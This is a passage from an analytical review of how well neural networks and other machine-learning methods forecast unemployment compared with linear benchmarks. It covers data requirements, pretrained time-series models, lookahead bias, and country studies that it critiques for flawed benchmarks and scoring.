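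Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tried 46 combinations of model and settings, so the best one would look good partly by chance. But the advantage at 12 months doesn't depend on picking the best one. With two methods of choosing the settings, the random forests and kernel ridge regressions on factors had ratios of 0.81 to 0.85, while the linear regressions on the same factors, with and without a ridge penalty, had ratios of 0.93 to 0.95.

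Only some nonlinear methods beat the autoregression. With only past unemployment as input, kernel ridge regression had a ratio of 0.87 at 12 months, compared with 1.01 for the random forest and 1.05 for support vector regression. Support vector regression uses the same kind of nonlinear comparison as kernel ridge regression but ignores small errors during training, which Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found usually reduced accuracy. A poor result for one nonlinear method is therefore weak evidence that the relationship is linear.

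The last row of the table shows that the measured gain from a nonlinear method depends on the linear benchmark. Ridge regression on all the series was 8% less accurate than the autoregression at 12 months, while the regression on factors was 7% more accurate. De Mol and colleagues had found ridge and factor forecasts about equally accurate for industrial production and prices, but this evidently does not hold for every target and every way of choosing the penalty. Kernel ridge regression on factors had a gain of 24% over ridge regression on all the series, twice its gain over the linear regression on factors.

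Chi and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion about nonlinearity with actual neural networks. They used 130 predictors to forecast the change in unemployment one month ahead. In the test period, from 2000 to 2024, these were the reductions in the average absolute error of the median forecast:

| | Reduction compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Network with linear activation | 7.0% |
| Network with the activation chosen by validation | 4.7% |

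The baseline, the median past change, is close to zero for monthly unemployment, so it is practically a no-change forecast. Neither reduction was statistically significant, and the linear version did slightly better. The search could also choose a linear activation function, so the network did not have to be nonlinear. The result agrees with the one-month column of the previous table, where nonlinear models using factors were no better than linear ones.

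The studies disagree about longer horizons. Chi and colleagues repeated their comparison for the change in unemployment one year ahead and again found the linear and nonlinear forecasts nearly identical. They support this with a pair of charts but give no error figures. The charts run through 2020 and 2021, when the 12-month change in unemployment swung from about +10 percentage points to about −9. The network's lead over ridge regression in Buckmann and Joseph's test was 0.05 points, which would be too small to see on that scale. The charts do rule out large differences in most months, but they cannot show whether the average error differed by a few per cent.

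The networks were also small, with at most two hidden layers of eight units, and Chi and colleagues describe their exercise as deliberately stylised. A larger or less heavily penalised network might have captured more nonlinearity, but it might equally have fitted more noise.

### A test with same-month data

Kim (2025), in *Unemployment Dynamics Forecasting with Machine-Learning Regression Models*, compared seven methods on US data and found linear regression the least accurate. Each method's error depended on how Kim had rescaled the inputs. With the best of six scalings for each method, the average error as a percentage of the unemployment rate was:

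| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.7% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 3.0% |
| Support vector regression | 3.1% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 3.7% |
| Linear regression by gradient descent | 5.1% |
| LSTM | 6.8% |
| Linear regression | 7.7% |

With unemployment at 4%, the random forest's error would be about 0.1 percentage points and linear regression's about 0.3. CatBoost was the weakest of the three tree methods, although Kim describes it in the abstract as the best method. The LSTM, which Kim also praises there, did only a little better than linear regression, and its error rose to 44% with the worst scaling.

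Kim's test differs from the others because its models estimated each month's unemployment from other figures for the same month. Kim used 30 series, including youth unemployment, part-time employment and claims for unemployment benefits, and did not include lagged values. Youth unemployment comes from the same household survey as the overall rate, so a forecaster could not have known it before the overall rate. Kim also filled gaps in the data with the next available value, which can put later information into earlier months.

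The inputs did not include the previous month's unemployment rate, which would have provided most of the current level. Linear regression instead estimated the level from series such as hospital beds and the retirement age of women. Kim does not report errors for an autoregression or a no-change forecast. The US rate moved by about 0.1 percentage points in an average month of 2024, so a no-change forecast for that year would have been about as accurate as the random forest.

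The sample was also too short for an unpenalised regression. Kim gives the period as January 2020 to December 2024, but the data table starts in January 2021, which leaves 48 months, including the test months, for 30 predictors. The errors suggest that OLS had no unique solution. Its mean squared error ranged from 0.13 to 0.29 across four scalings that only multiplied predictors by constants or added constants to them. Such scaling should not change an OLS forecast, because the coefficients adjust to compensate. It can do so when a regression has more coefficients than training months, because the scaling then affects which solution the software returns.

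The linear regression therefore did poorly because it was overfitted, and its result is weak evidence about whether unemployment is nonlinear. A regression with a ridge penalty or a few well-chosen predictors would have been a fairer benchmark.

### Why the results conflict

Dividing each nonlinear model's error by that of a linear model makes the tests other than Kim's exercise easier to compare. A ratio below 1 means the nonlinear model was more accurate. The rows for kernel ridge regression use root mean squared errors, and the others use average absolute errors.

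| Comparison | Horizon | Inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder and autoregression | 12 months | Past unemployment | 0.68 |
| Average of four networks and autoregression | 12 months | Past unemployment | 1.00 |
| Network and ridge regression | 12 months | Nine series and past unemployment | 0.92 |
| Network and AR1 | 12 months | As above for the network, past unemployment for the AR1 | 0.97 |
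| Network and OLS | 12 months | Three factors | 0.98 |
| Kernel ridge and linear regression | 12 months | Factors and past unemployment | 0.88 |
| Kernel ridge and linear regression | 1 month | Factors and past unemployment | 1.00 |
| Network and linear network | 1 month | 130 series | 1.03 |

The forecast horizon explains the results in the bottom two rows. Much of the change in unemployment from one month to the next is sampling error in the household survey, which no model can predict. Even the better of Chi and colleagues' two models improved on the baseline by only 7%, so nonlinearity could add little. Over a year, real changes in unemployment are much larger than the sampling error, and a nonlinear response to falling production or share prices has time to appear.

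A neural network's advantage depends on which linear model it is compared with, because some linear models forecast better than others. In Buckmann and Joseph's test, the same network forecasts had more than twice as large an advantage over ridge regression as over an AR1. A claim that a network "beat linear regression" is therefore hard to judge without knowing whether it also beat the best linear model the researchers could have used.

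The choice of inputs can reduce the need for a nonlinear model. With nine separate series, a linear model can't represent a downturn in which several of them fall together and the combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. A factor measures that common fall directly, so a linear model that uses the factor may capture much of the effect. This would explain why Buckmann and Joseph's network lost most of its advantage once OLS also had factors.

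It is unclear why kernel ridge regression kept a 12% advantage on factors in the test by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues. The advantage may come from their test period, which started ten years earlier and so included the deep recession of 1981–82, or from their models' ability to use several lags of each factor. Kernel ridge regression may also suit short economic series better than a neural network does. The error measure isn't the reason, because they found the same pattern with absolute errors. Testing both methods on the same factors and the same months of unemployment data, and reporting the errors separately, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

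## How much data each method needs

It is only partly true that neural networks need far more data than a regression. Monthly unemployment series rarely reach 1,000 observations, but the number of observations is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from a series.

### Eight recessions in 720 months

Sixty years of monthly data, say from 1960 to 2019, contain 720 observations but much less information than 720 independent observations would. One reason is persistence. If neighbouring months have a correlation of ρ, which fades steadily with distance, the average of n months is only as precise as the average of

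n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent observations. With ρ at 0.99, 720 months are worth fewer than four. A regression on levels therefore depends on a long-run average that sixty years of data barely pin down.

Using 12-month changes removes most of this persistence but creates overlap, since 720 months contain only 60 separate years. The cost also depends on the predictor. For estimating a single slope, n months are worth about

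n / (1 + 2 × Σ rₖsₖ)

independent observations, where rₖ is the correlation between the predictor and its own value k months earlier, and sₖ is the same for the forecast error. If overlap is the only source of correlation, 720 months are worth about 260 observations when the predictor is three-month growth in industrial production, and about 90 when it is the past year's change in unemployment.

Recessions are even scarcer. The United States had eight between 1960 and 2019, covering about 90 of the 720 months. Using weekly or daily data would increase the number of observations without adding any recessions.

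A single recession can also largely determine a regression's estimates. Buckmann and Joseph note that the 12-month change in US unemployment was at least one percentage point for 23 months in a row, from May 2008 to March 2010. Those 23 observations all came from the same recession. When they trained ridge regression on data from before the financial crisis, past changes in unemployment had no predictive power in the model. Once the training data included the crisis, the model predicted that a rise in unemployment would be followed by another rise.

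### Bias and variance

Suppose history could run many times with the same economy but different random shocks, and a forecaster fitted the same model each time. The forecasts would differ from run to run, and their spread is the model's variance. Their average might also miss the best possible forecast, and that gap is the model's bias. The expected squared error is

noise + bias² + variance

where the noise is the part of unemployment that no model could predict.

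Penalties work by accepting some bias in exchange for less variance. Suppose a coefficient has a true value of 0.5, and OLS estimates it without bias but with a standard error of 0.4. Multiplying the estimate by a fixed fraction, as ridge regression does in the simplest case, gives these squared errors for the coefficient:

| Share of the OLS estimate kept | Bias² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
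| 100% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 60% | 0.040 | 0.058 | 0.098 |
| 0% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |

Keeping 60% of the estimate is close to the best choice. With four times as much independent data, the standard error would halve from 0.4 to 0.2, and the best share of the estimate to keep would rise to 86%. The right penalty therefore depends on the length of the series.

More data reduces variance but not the bias that comes from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. Even if the true relationship is curved, the line can forecast better than a neural network when there is little data, though the network should be more accurate once there is enough.

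### The cost of each extra predictor

For OLS, there is a formula for the variance. Suppose the true relationship is linear, the errors are independent with variance σ², and the p predictors are normally distributed. With n independent observations, the expected squared error on new data is

σ² × (1 + p / (n − p − 1))

The 1 is the noise, and the fraction is the cost of having to estimate the coefficients. (The intercept adds roughly another 1/n.)

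| Observations | Predictors | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 240 months | 10 | 4% |
| 240 months | 97 | 68% |
| 80 quarters | 10 | 14% |

In linear regression, the error from estimating coefficients grows faster than the number of predictors, because each one adds a coefficient to estimate and reduces the surplus of months over predictors. With 200 predictors and 240 months of data, the squared forecast error would be about six times the variance of the noise.

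The first and last rows both cover twenty years, with the same recessions. The monthly figure is lower only because the formula treats the months as independent. For 12-month forecasts from three-month growth rates, 240 months are equivalent to about 86 independent observations, for which the formula gives an extra error of 13%. This rough calculation suggests that the quarterly figure is more realistic.

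The formula also shows when a curve is worth fitting. Suppose that ignoring a curved relationship adds 5% to the squared error of a ten-predictor regression, and that adding the squares of the ten predictors would capture the curve. With 240 independent observations, going from 10 to 20 predictors raises the estimation error from about 4% to 9%, which roughly cancels the gain from fitting the curve. With 86 observations, it rises from 13% to 31%, so the straight line forecasts better even though the true relationship is curved.

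### Why there is no such formula for a network

A network with ten predictors and one hidden layer of eight units has 97 weights and constants. If it is penalised, it can train on 60 months of data, even though the formula's denominator is negative for p = 97 at that length. The formula therefore can't be used to conclude that the network needs several hundred months.

Ridge regression has the same problem, but there it can be solved by adding up the fractions that ridge keeps of each principal component. Each fraction is d / (d + ν/T), where d is the component's variance, and their sum is the effective number of coefficients. If ν/T is 2, three components with variances of 20, 2 and 0.1 count as 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.05, or about 1.5 coefficients.

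A forecaster cannot work out a comparable sum for a network in advance. Ridge fits coefficients to fixed terms, whereas a network also learns the terms from the outcomes it is trained to predict. Dropout, early stopping and averaging limit how closely a network can fit the data without changing the number of weights.

In 1982, Charles Stone showed how fast any method can learn an unknown smooth function in the worst case. The rate falls sharply as the number of inputs rises. Halving the squared estimation error takes about 11 times as much data for a function of ten inputs with two derivatives, compared with about twice as much for a linear regression. But Buckmann and Joseph, who cite this result, consider such theoretical rates mostly impractical for real problems. A network needs less data if the true relationship is simpler than the worst case, for example nearly linear.

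### Accuracy with 5 to 40 years of training data

A more useful approach is to vary the length of the training data and measure the errors. Buckmann and Joseph did this for their forecasts of the 12-month change in US unemployment, using rolling windows of different lengths and the same test months from 1990 to 2019. These are the mean absolute errors in percentage points:

| Months of training data | Neural network | Ridge regression | Random forest | AR1 |
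|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 120 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 240 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 360 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 480 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| All available | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Ridge regression is not the most accurate method in any row of the table, though it should be in the top rows if networks needed far more data than regressions. The random forest, another flexible method, was as accurate with ten years of data as with forty.

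The network's small lead at 60 months is not a reason to use it, because every model in the table did worse with that little data than a no-change forecast would have. Average annual unemployment moved by about 0.7 points a year over the test period, so a no-change forecast would have missed by roughly that much. Five years of data often contain no recession, and no method can learn from such data what happens during one.

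Both methods improved a lot as the window lengthened to 240 months. From 240 to 480 months, the network's lead over ridge regression grew from 0.03 to 0.06 points, but two-thirds of that increase came from ridge regression getting worse. Buckmann and Joseph's explanation is that a linear model has to fit one set of slopes to the whole history, while a flexible model can learn separate responses for different periods. A longer history therefore helps a linear model only while the old relationships still hold. Because the data start in 1959, the longest windows can't have been full for the earliest forecasts, so the actual window lengths in the bottom rows differ less than the labels suggest.

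Careful tuning and averaging also helped these networks a lot. A single large network with default settings would probably have done much worse on 60 months of data. A tuned network can work with little data because tuning can select a small network with a strong penalty, which produces forecasts close to a linear model's.

A carefully regularised network does not seem to need much more data than ridge regression to match its accuracy, but beating it by a useful margin is harder. The largest gap in the table is 0.06 points. It comes from one country and one test period with three recessions, and the 12-month forecasts overlap, so a lead of that size could easily be luck.

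### What happens when the penalty is removed

The help matters because the two methods fail very differently without it. Chi and colleagues measured this for one-month forecasts of US unemployment from 130 predictors. Their complexity index, which runs from 0 for a constant forecast to 1 for a model with no penalty, is

complexity = variance of the fitted values with the penalty / variance of the fitted values without it

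Chi and colleagues calculated both variances on the training data up to 1980. With so many predictors, a model with no penalty fits that data almost perfectly. (At one point they describe the denominator as the variance of the constant forecasts, but that would be close to zero, so the formula must be the correct version.) A large network with a strong penalty can have the same index as a small one with a weak penalty. They report that models with the same index had similar accuracy, which makes the index useful.

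The table compares the average absolute error of the median forecast from 2000 to 2024 with that of the constant forecast. The linear model is the same network with a linear activation function.

| Complexity | Linear model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4% | −5% |
| 0.2 | −7% | −6% |
| 0.4 | −2% | 0% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +3% |
| 0.7 | +8% | +12% |
| 0.8 | +11% | +18% |
| 0.9 | +12% | +33% |
| 1.0 | +13% | +50% |

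Up to a complexity of about 0.5, the two columns are almost the same. Beyond that, the network's performance deteriorates much faster than the linear model's. Setting the penalty too low therefore makes a linear model's forecasts moderately worse and a network's far worse. This may be why networks have a reputation for needing more data.

The best complexity also depends on how much information the predictors contain about the quantity being forecast. Chi and colleagues also forecast the 95th percentile of the monthly change, which the actual change should exceed in only one month in twenty. They scored this forecast with a loss that weights misses 19 times as heavily when the actual change is above the forecast as when it is below. The network's loss was 29% lower than the baseline's at a complexity of 0.2 and 21% lower at 0.5, where the median forecast was worse than the baseline. The 130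 series evidently contain more information about the risk of a sharp rise than about a typical month, so a weaker penalty works for the 95th percentile. With no penalty, however, the loss was 30% higher than the baseline's.

### Pooling countries

The most direct way to add recessions to the training data is to train one model on many countries. In a fully pooled model, all countries share the same weights, usually with a separate intercept for each. In a partially pooled model, each country has its own weights, but a penalty pulls them towards the average across countries, much as ridge regression pulls weights towards zero.

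Twenty countries with sixty years of data each provide 1,200 country-years, but many of their recessions happened at the same time, notably in 2008–09 and 2020. If the forecast errors of m countries have a correlation of c with one another, they are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

independent countries. With 20 countries and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. Pooling helps most with recessions that hit only some countries.

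Pooling data across countries adds bias if the countries differ. According to research on Okun's law, unemployment responds to output much more strongly in some countries than in others, so a fully pooled model will be wrong for most of them. Partial pooling reduces this bias.

A pooled model also needs a stricter test. If a model that forecasts US unemployment for 2009 is trained on Canadian data from 2009, the training data already include the recession. The forecaster has to end the training data for all countries at the same date.

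Carriero and colleagues found that training DeepAR on all their US series at once did not help. This is the closest evidence in the American tests on pooling unemployment rates from twenty countries, but it is weak because they pooled different economic series from one country.

### Adding predictors

Adding predictors can improve a forecast even though it doesn't add recessions to the data. Each series is a noisy measure of the state of the economy, and combining many of them cancels some of the noise.

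Whether that outweighs the added estimation error depends on the penalty. When Buckmann and Joseph replaced their ten predictors with 97, the error of OLS rose from 0.65 to 0.80 points, while ridge regression's fell from 0.64 to 0.58 and the network's from 0.59 to 0.57. All three methods did better still with factors. A short history is therefore a reason to avoid a large set of predictors only when the model uses neither a penalty nor factors.

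### Pretrained time-series models

Another approach is to learn most of the weights from other data. A time-series foundation model is a large neural network trained on a huge collection of series, from electricity use and road traffic to web visits and sales. Examples include Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai. Salesforce trained the second version of Moirai on 27 billion observations. The forecaster gives the model the unemployment rate's history, and the model returns a forecast without changing its weights. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review of the field, calls this zero-shot forecasting.

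Using a pretrained network without refitting it removes the variance that comes from fitting weights to a short series. But the forecasts will be biased if unemployment behaves unlike the series the network was trained on, only a small part of which are economic data.

These models do well on general collections of forecasting tasks. On one such collection, GIFT-Eval, the review reports that three zero-shot models each had lower average losses than every statistical and neural baseline. They do less well on economic data. In a 2024 study revised in August 2026, Carriero and colleagues compared six pretrained models with standard methods on 120 monthly US series from 1985 to 2019. Of the pretrained models, only Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai were competitive with an AR1. At 12 months, the median root mean squared errors of these three, a factor model and a Bayesian VAR (a vector autoregression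 with a penalty similar to ridge regression's) were all within 1% of the AR1's. The pretrained models were also more likely to produce an occasional absurd forecast.

Newer versions are more accurate. In a later comparison, Chronos-2 had the lowest median error of the models at every horizon, 5.5% below the AR1's at one month and 2.1% below at 12 months. In the main comparison, however, the small neural network with 12 lags had the lowest median error one month ahead on the 31 labour market series, 9.5% below the AR1's.

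Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, report results for the unemployment rate itself. They used real-time data from August 1999 to December 2024 and left out forecasts for the first half of 2020. These are root mean squared errors divided by the AR1's:

| | Current month | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
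| Factor model | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Moirai 2 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| MACROCAST | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Chronos-2 and the Bayesian VAR both cut the error of one-month-ahead forecasts by 19% compared with the AR1. Training on billions of observations from other fields therefore improved accuracy about as much as fitting a penalised linear model to US data. The AR1 is also easy to beat at this horizon, because it uses only the latest monthly change, much of which is sampling error.

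No model clearly beat the AR1 at six months or more, which may be due more to the target than to the models. The standard FRED-MD transformation turns unemployment into monthly changes, so the 12-month column appears to score forecasts of the change in a single month a year ahead, which nobody can forecast well. The total change over the year, which policymakers need, is more predictable, but these results don't show how well pretrained models forecast it.

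Short samples can also be a problem when adapting a pretrained model to economic data. In a 2026 study that Carriero and colleagues cite, Guerron-Quintana and colleagues trained Chronos-2 further on a short economic sample, and its forecasts of most series got worse. They attributed this to overfitting.

### When the training data include the test period

Pretrained models' test scores may also overstate their accuracy. A model released in 2025 may have trained on data up to 2024, so in a test on the 2008 recession it may be forecasting something it has already seen. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* treats this as separate from whether a forecast is zero-shot, which only means that the model wasn't refitted to the target. According to Carriero and colleagues, the listed training data for at least three of the models they tested includes a large share of the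 FRED-MD series. Leaving the unemployment rate out of the training data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because payrolls, electricity use and foreign unemployment also show when each recession began.

Carriero and colleagues distinguish this from a second leak, in which the model learns from revised figures that forecasters didn't have at the time. The second leak matters less for unemployment than for output because agencies revise the unemployment rate very little.

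Retraining a large model on data up to 1999, then 2000 and so on would be too expensive, so Carriero and colleagues instead gave the linear models the same hindsight. They fitted the Bayesian VAR and the factor model to all the data up to 2022 and then "forecast" the years from 1985 to 2019. With this hindsight, both models beat the AR1 on most series at all horizons and were clearly more accurate than the pretrained models. This shows how much hindsight can help even a linear model that can't memorise individual months, but it doesn't prove that hindsight helped the pretrained models.

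MACROCAST avoids both leaks. Its network has about a million weights, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2. It first trains on roughly ten million artificial series made of trends, cycles, jumps and random noise. For each forecast date, Carriero and colleagues then fit Bayesian VARs, factor models and autoregressions to the data available on that date and use them to simulate new histories. They create more histories by splicing together random blocks of the real data. Training the network on all these histories takes about nine minutes.

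Each date has 2,100 simulated histories of 400 months, or 70,000 years of data. The simulations add no new evidence about recessions, since they all come from the same few decades of real data. Most are generated by linear models, in which unemployment falls as fast as it rises. Training on them works like a penalty that pulls the network towards standard linear forecasts.

MACROCAST cut the one-month error for unemployment by only 4%, compared with 19% for Chronos-2. The Bayesian VAR also achieved 19% without access to later figures, so leaked data need not explain the difference. For payroll employment, MACROCAST was the most accurate model at one month, with an error 25% below the AR1's. Leakage is still a reason to distrust the scores of pretrained models, but nobody has shown how much of their accuracy on unemployment it explains.

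### Language models

Contamination is worse for general language models, which are trained on decades of economic news as well as the figures. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a language model for past values of economic series. It often reproduced figures from before the end of its training data almost exactly, even when they disguised the data or told it to respect a historical cut-off. Cut-off instructions are common because, as *Fake Date Tests* (2026) points out, too little economic data has appeared since the models' release to judge their forecasts with confidence.

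Removing the dates doesn't help much either. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) tested the language model gpt-6-luna on undated snapshots of the economy from 147 different months. The model named the exact month in 81% of queries and came within a month for all snapshots except August and September 2026, which fall after its training data ended. However, a model that can recall a period doesn't necessarily use the memory. The paper found no sign that recall errors had carried over into its forecasts of consumer confidence.

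*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* proposes asking the model whether a series rose or fell in a given month, to estimate how likely it is to have memorised the outcome, and then testing whether its forecasts have more predictive power for the months it is more likely to have memorised. It is safer to use only outcomes from after the training data end, as *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) mostly did for its labour market forecasts.

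Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, collected every forecast before the official figure came out. Four language models from 2025, all with web search, estimated 16 US indicators every hour for the months from November 2025 to March 2026. All four scored about the same as the consensus of professional economists on the two labour market indicators, payrolls and the unemployment rate. In simulated bets on the unemployment rate, the best model earned more than the Chicago Fed's model.

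The hourly bets covered the rates for only two months, February and March, so two published figures decided them all. Each bet was also on a month that was ending or already over, so the results don't measure how well a method forecasts a year ahead. A live test of year-ahead forecasts produces about one independent outcome a year, so a model released in 2026 would not have thirty outcomes until 2056.

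## Results for other countries

Most tests outside the United States are small, and the most accurate method varies between them. Linear regression was the most accurate in a test on 44 countries, a random forest in Sri Lanka, a neural network in South Africa and boosted trees in the United Kingdom. In most of these tests, the models had different information or forecast different distances ahead, which explains the rankings better than any differences between the countries.

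### When only one model knows past unemployment

In *Forecasting Unemployment Rate for Multiple Countries Using a New Method*, Aljinbaz and Al Rahhal (2024) pooled yearly World Bank data for 44 countries. They turned each country's history into overlapping samples, each pairing three years of data with the following year's unemployment rate. This gave 29 samples per country up to 2022, or 1,276 in all. They used about a fifth of these for validation and kept 2023 for the final test.

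Their linear regression used only the unemployment rates of the previous three years. Their three networks used up to 153 other series, from GDP to fertility and road deaths, but not past unemployment. For the best network, a genetic algorithm picked 83 of the series by trying many combinations and recombining the ones that scored well. The MAEs are in percentage points:

| | Validation R² | Validation MAE | 2023 R² | 2023 MAE |
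|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on past unemployment | 0.964 | 0.56 | 0.989 | 0.32 |
| Network with genetic algorithm | 0.945 | 0.78 | 0.919 | 0.99 |
| Network with all 153 series | 0.927 | 0.89 | 0.857 | 1.14 |
| Five networks combined by a regression | 0.921 | 0.99 | 0.860 | 1.37 |

The regression was much more accurate than the networks, but almost any model that used last year's unemployment rate would have been. Aljinbaz and Al Rahhal also tested a no-change forecast, and its R-squared of 0.958 was higher than any network's in validation. They deliberately left past unemployment out of the networks' inputs because it is so closely correlated with the outcome. The test therefore shows that last year's unemployment is a better predictor than 153 other series, but not how accurate a network would have been with the same three inputs as the regression.

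The regression barely improved on a no-change forecast. Its R-squared and RMSE imply that the validation rates had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, much of it due to permanent differences between countries. If the no-change score comes from the same data, the no-change forecast had an RMSE of about 0.92 points, against 0.85 for the regression. By average percentage error, the no-change forecast was slightly better, at 9.3% against 10.2%.

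All three networks did worse in 2023 than in validation. One likely reason is that the slicing method lets the forecaster split the years at random. Slow-moving series such as population practically identify the country, so a network can interpolate between the years on either side of a validation year, but it couldn't interpolate for 2023. All 44 test points come from one calm year, so they are weak evidence of how any of the models would do in a recession.

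### When one model looks further ahead

*Forecasting the South African Unemployment Rate* (2026) compares an LSTM with an ARIMAX model on 71 quarters of data from 2008 to 2025. ARIMAX is an autoregression, usually on changes, that can also use its own past errors. It adds extra predictors, here the number of discouraged jobseekers and the number of people outside the labour force. The ARIMAX model missed by 4.51 points on average and the LSTM by 0.73 (0.95 in a second table in the paper). A Diebold–Mariano test of the difference in accuracy gave a p-value of zero to four decimal places.

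The two models probably forecast over different horizons. The ARIMAX model's 95% range widens from ±2.2 points in the first test quarter to ±11.6 in the last, as expected for a single forecast running 14 quarters ahead. The LSTM's range stays at ±1.8 throughout, which suggests that it forecast one quarter at a time, using the actual rate up to the quarter before.

If so, the right benchmark is the previous quarter's rate. South Africa's official rate moved by 0.63 points in an average quarter of the test, so a no-change forecast would have beaten the LSTM. (The paper's errors match the official figures only if its forecasts are dated one quarter later, from the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025. The 0.63 is for those quarters.)

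The LSTM got the level about right. Its forecasts all lay between 31.9% and 33.2%, while the ARIMAX forecasts climbed to 38%. But replacing all 14 LSTM forecasts with their average, 32.6%, would have cut the error from 0.73 to 0.52 points, so the ups and downs it predicted made the forecasts worse. This is unsurprising given that the network had at most 48 training examples and, with one input series, its first layer alone has 40,800 weights.

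Tran and Tran (2025), in *Econometric modeling of unemployment rate in the United Kingdom*, trained four models on 260 months of data and tested them on the next 66 months, from September 2018 to February 2024. XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, had an average error of 0.20 percentage points, a random forest 0.21, an ARIMAX model 0.29 and an ARIMA model 0.32. The study did not include a neural network.

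The ARIMA forecasts move only from 4.1% to 4.2% over the whole test, so they appear to be a single forecast, made in August 2018, for the next five and a half years. According to the formula in the paper, the tree models estimated each month's unemployment from the same month's economic output. Tran and Tran recommend XGBoost for medium- and long-term forecasts, but it would need a forecast of output to predict unemployment in future months.

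Repeating the previous month's rate would have been more accurate than all four models, with an error of 0.09 points, less than half XGBoost's. This benchmark is unusually strong in Britain because each monthly figure is a three-month average, so neighbouring figures share two months of data.

### How four quarters decide a ranking

Gunawardhana (2024), in *Forecasting Unemployment Rate in Sri Lanka using Selected Macroeconomic Variables*, a conference paper from the country's central bank, used quarterly data from 1998 to mid-2024. The predictors included output growth, inflation, exports and tourist earnings. The linear model was a vector error correction model (VECM), which is a VAR with extra terms that pull the series back towards long-run relationships. The test covered four quarters:

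| | Q3 2023 | Q4 2023 | Q1 2024 | Q2 2024 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rate (%) | 4.70 | 4.30 | 4.50 | 4.70 | |
| Random forest | 4.71 | 4.71 | 4.46 | 4.76 | 0.13 |
| Support vector regression | 4.79 | 4.76 | 4.80 | 4.62 | 0.23 |
| XGBoost | 4.77 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.04 | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 4.99 | 5.27 | 5.17 | 4.98 | 0.55 |
| VECM | 7.31 | 3.57 | 3.66 | 9.34 | 2.20 |

The random forest was closer than support vector regression in every quarter, but most of its lead comes from the first quarter of 2024. If that figure had been 4.7% instead of 4.5%, the two methods would have practically tied, and even the US rate is only accurate to about 0.2 points. The order of second and third place is just as sensitive to a single quarter, since dropping either the fourth quarter of 2023 or the second quarter of 2024 puts XGBoost ahead of support vector regression.

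A Diebold–Mariano test comparing the random forest with support vector regression gives a statistic of 1.9 after the small-sample correction, below the value of about 3.2 needed for significance at the 5% level with four observations. Even if the two methods were equally good and the quarters independent, there would be a one-in-eight chance that one of them would be more accurate in all four quarters.

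The random forest's lead over the neural network does pass that test, with a statistic of 4.2. But the test treats the network's four errors as independent, when they repeat one mistake about the level of unemployment. The network forecast about 5% in every quarter, close to the 5.2% recorded just before the test period.

The unemployment rate hardly moved during the test, so a constant forecast of 4.55%, the average of the four outcomes, would have had a smaller squared error than any of the models, although nobody could have known that average in advance. A no-change forecast, which repeats the previous quarter's rate, would have missed by 0.33 points on average. The random forest was more accurate than this overall, though it was closer in only three of the four quarters.

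The VECM's wild swings reflect the way this model was specified more than a general weakness of linear models. Its unemployment equation uses eight lags of seven economic series, so it has at least 56 coefficients to fit on 100 quarters of data. The scores Gunawardhana used to choose the number of lags improved to minus infinity at ten lags, which happens when a model fits the training data perfectly. An autoregression with one or two lags would have been a more useful comparison.

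Test periods are often very short. For example, *Malaysia Unemployment Rate Forecasting* (Yasar and Nor, 2024) compares an ARIMA model with a neural network on seven months of test data.

### A scoring error in Central Europe

Madaras (2024), in *Deep Learning Algorithm Forecasting the Unemployment Rates in the Central European Countries*, compared four methods in Czechia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. The data cover 152 months ending in August 2022, with the last ten used for testing. A network with one hidden layer was the most accurate method in every country except Slovakia, often by a large margin. In Czechia its average error was 0.31 points, compared with 4.01 for ARIMA.

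The ARIMA error reported for Czechia, 4.01 percentage points, seems too large for a country where unemployment was below 3%. The paper also gives each error as a percentage of the actual rate, so dividing the error in points by the percentage error gives roughly the average unemployment rate in the test data. For the winning network in Czechia, this is 0.31 / 13.3%, or 2.3%, which is about right. For ARIMA, it is 4.01 / 64.1%, or 6.3%, which is close to the rate in Slovakia.

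The same calculation gives between 6.1% and 6.3% for ARIMA, the random forest and a convolutional network in all five countries. Madaras therefore almost certainly scored these three methods against Slovak unemployment everywhere. Only the Slovak results allow a comparison, and there the order is different:

| Slovakia | MAE |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.091 |
| ARIMA | 0.093 |
| Convolutional network | 0.113 |
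| Network with one hidden layer | 0.184 |

The random forest's lead over ARIMA is 0.002 points, which is nothing. Both networks were less accurate than ARIMA.

### The euro area, the Mediterranean and Russia

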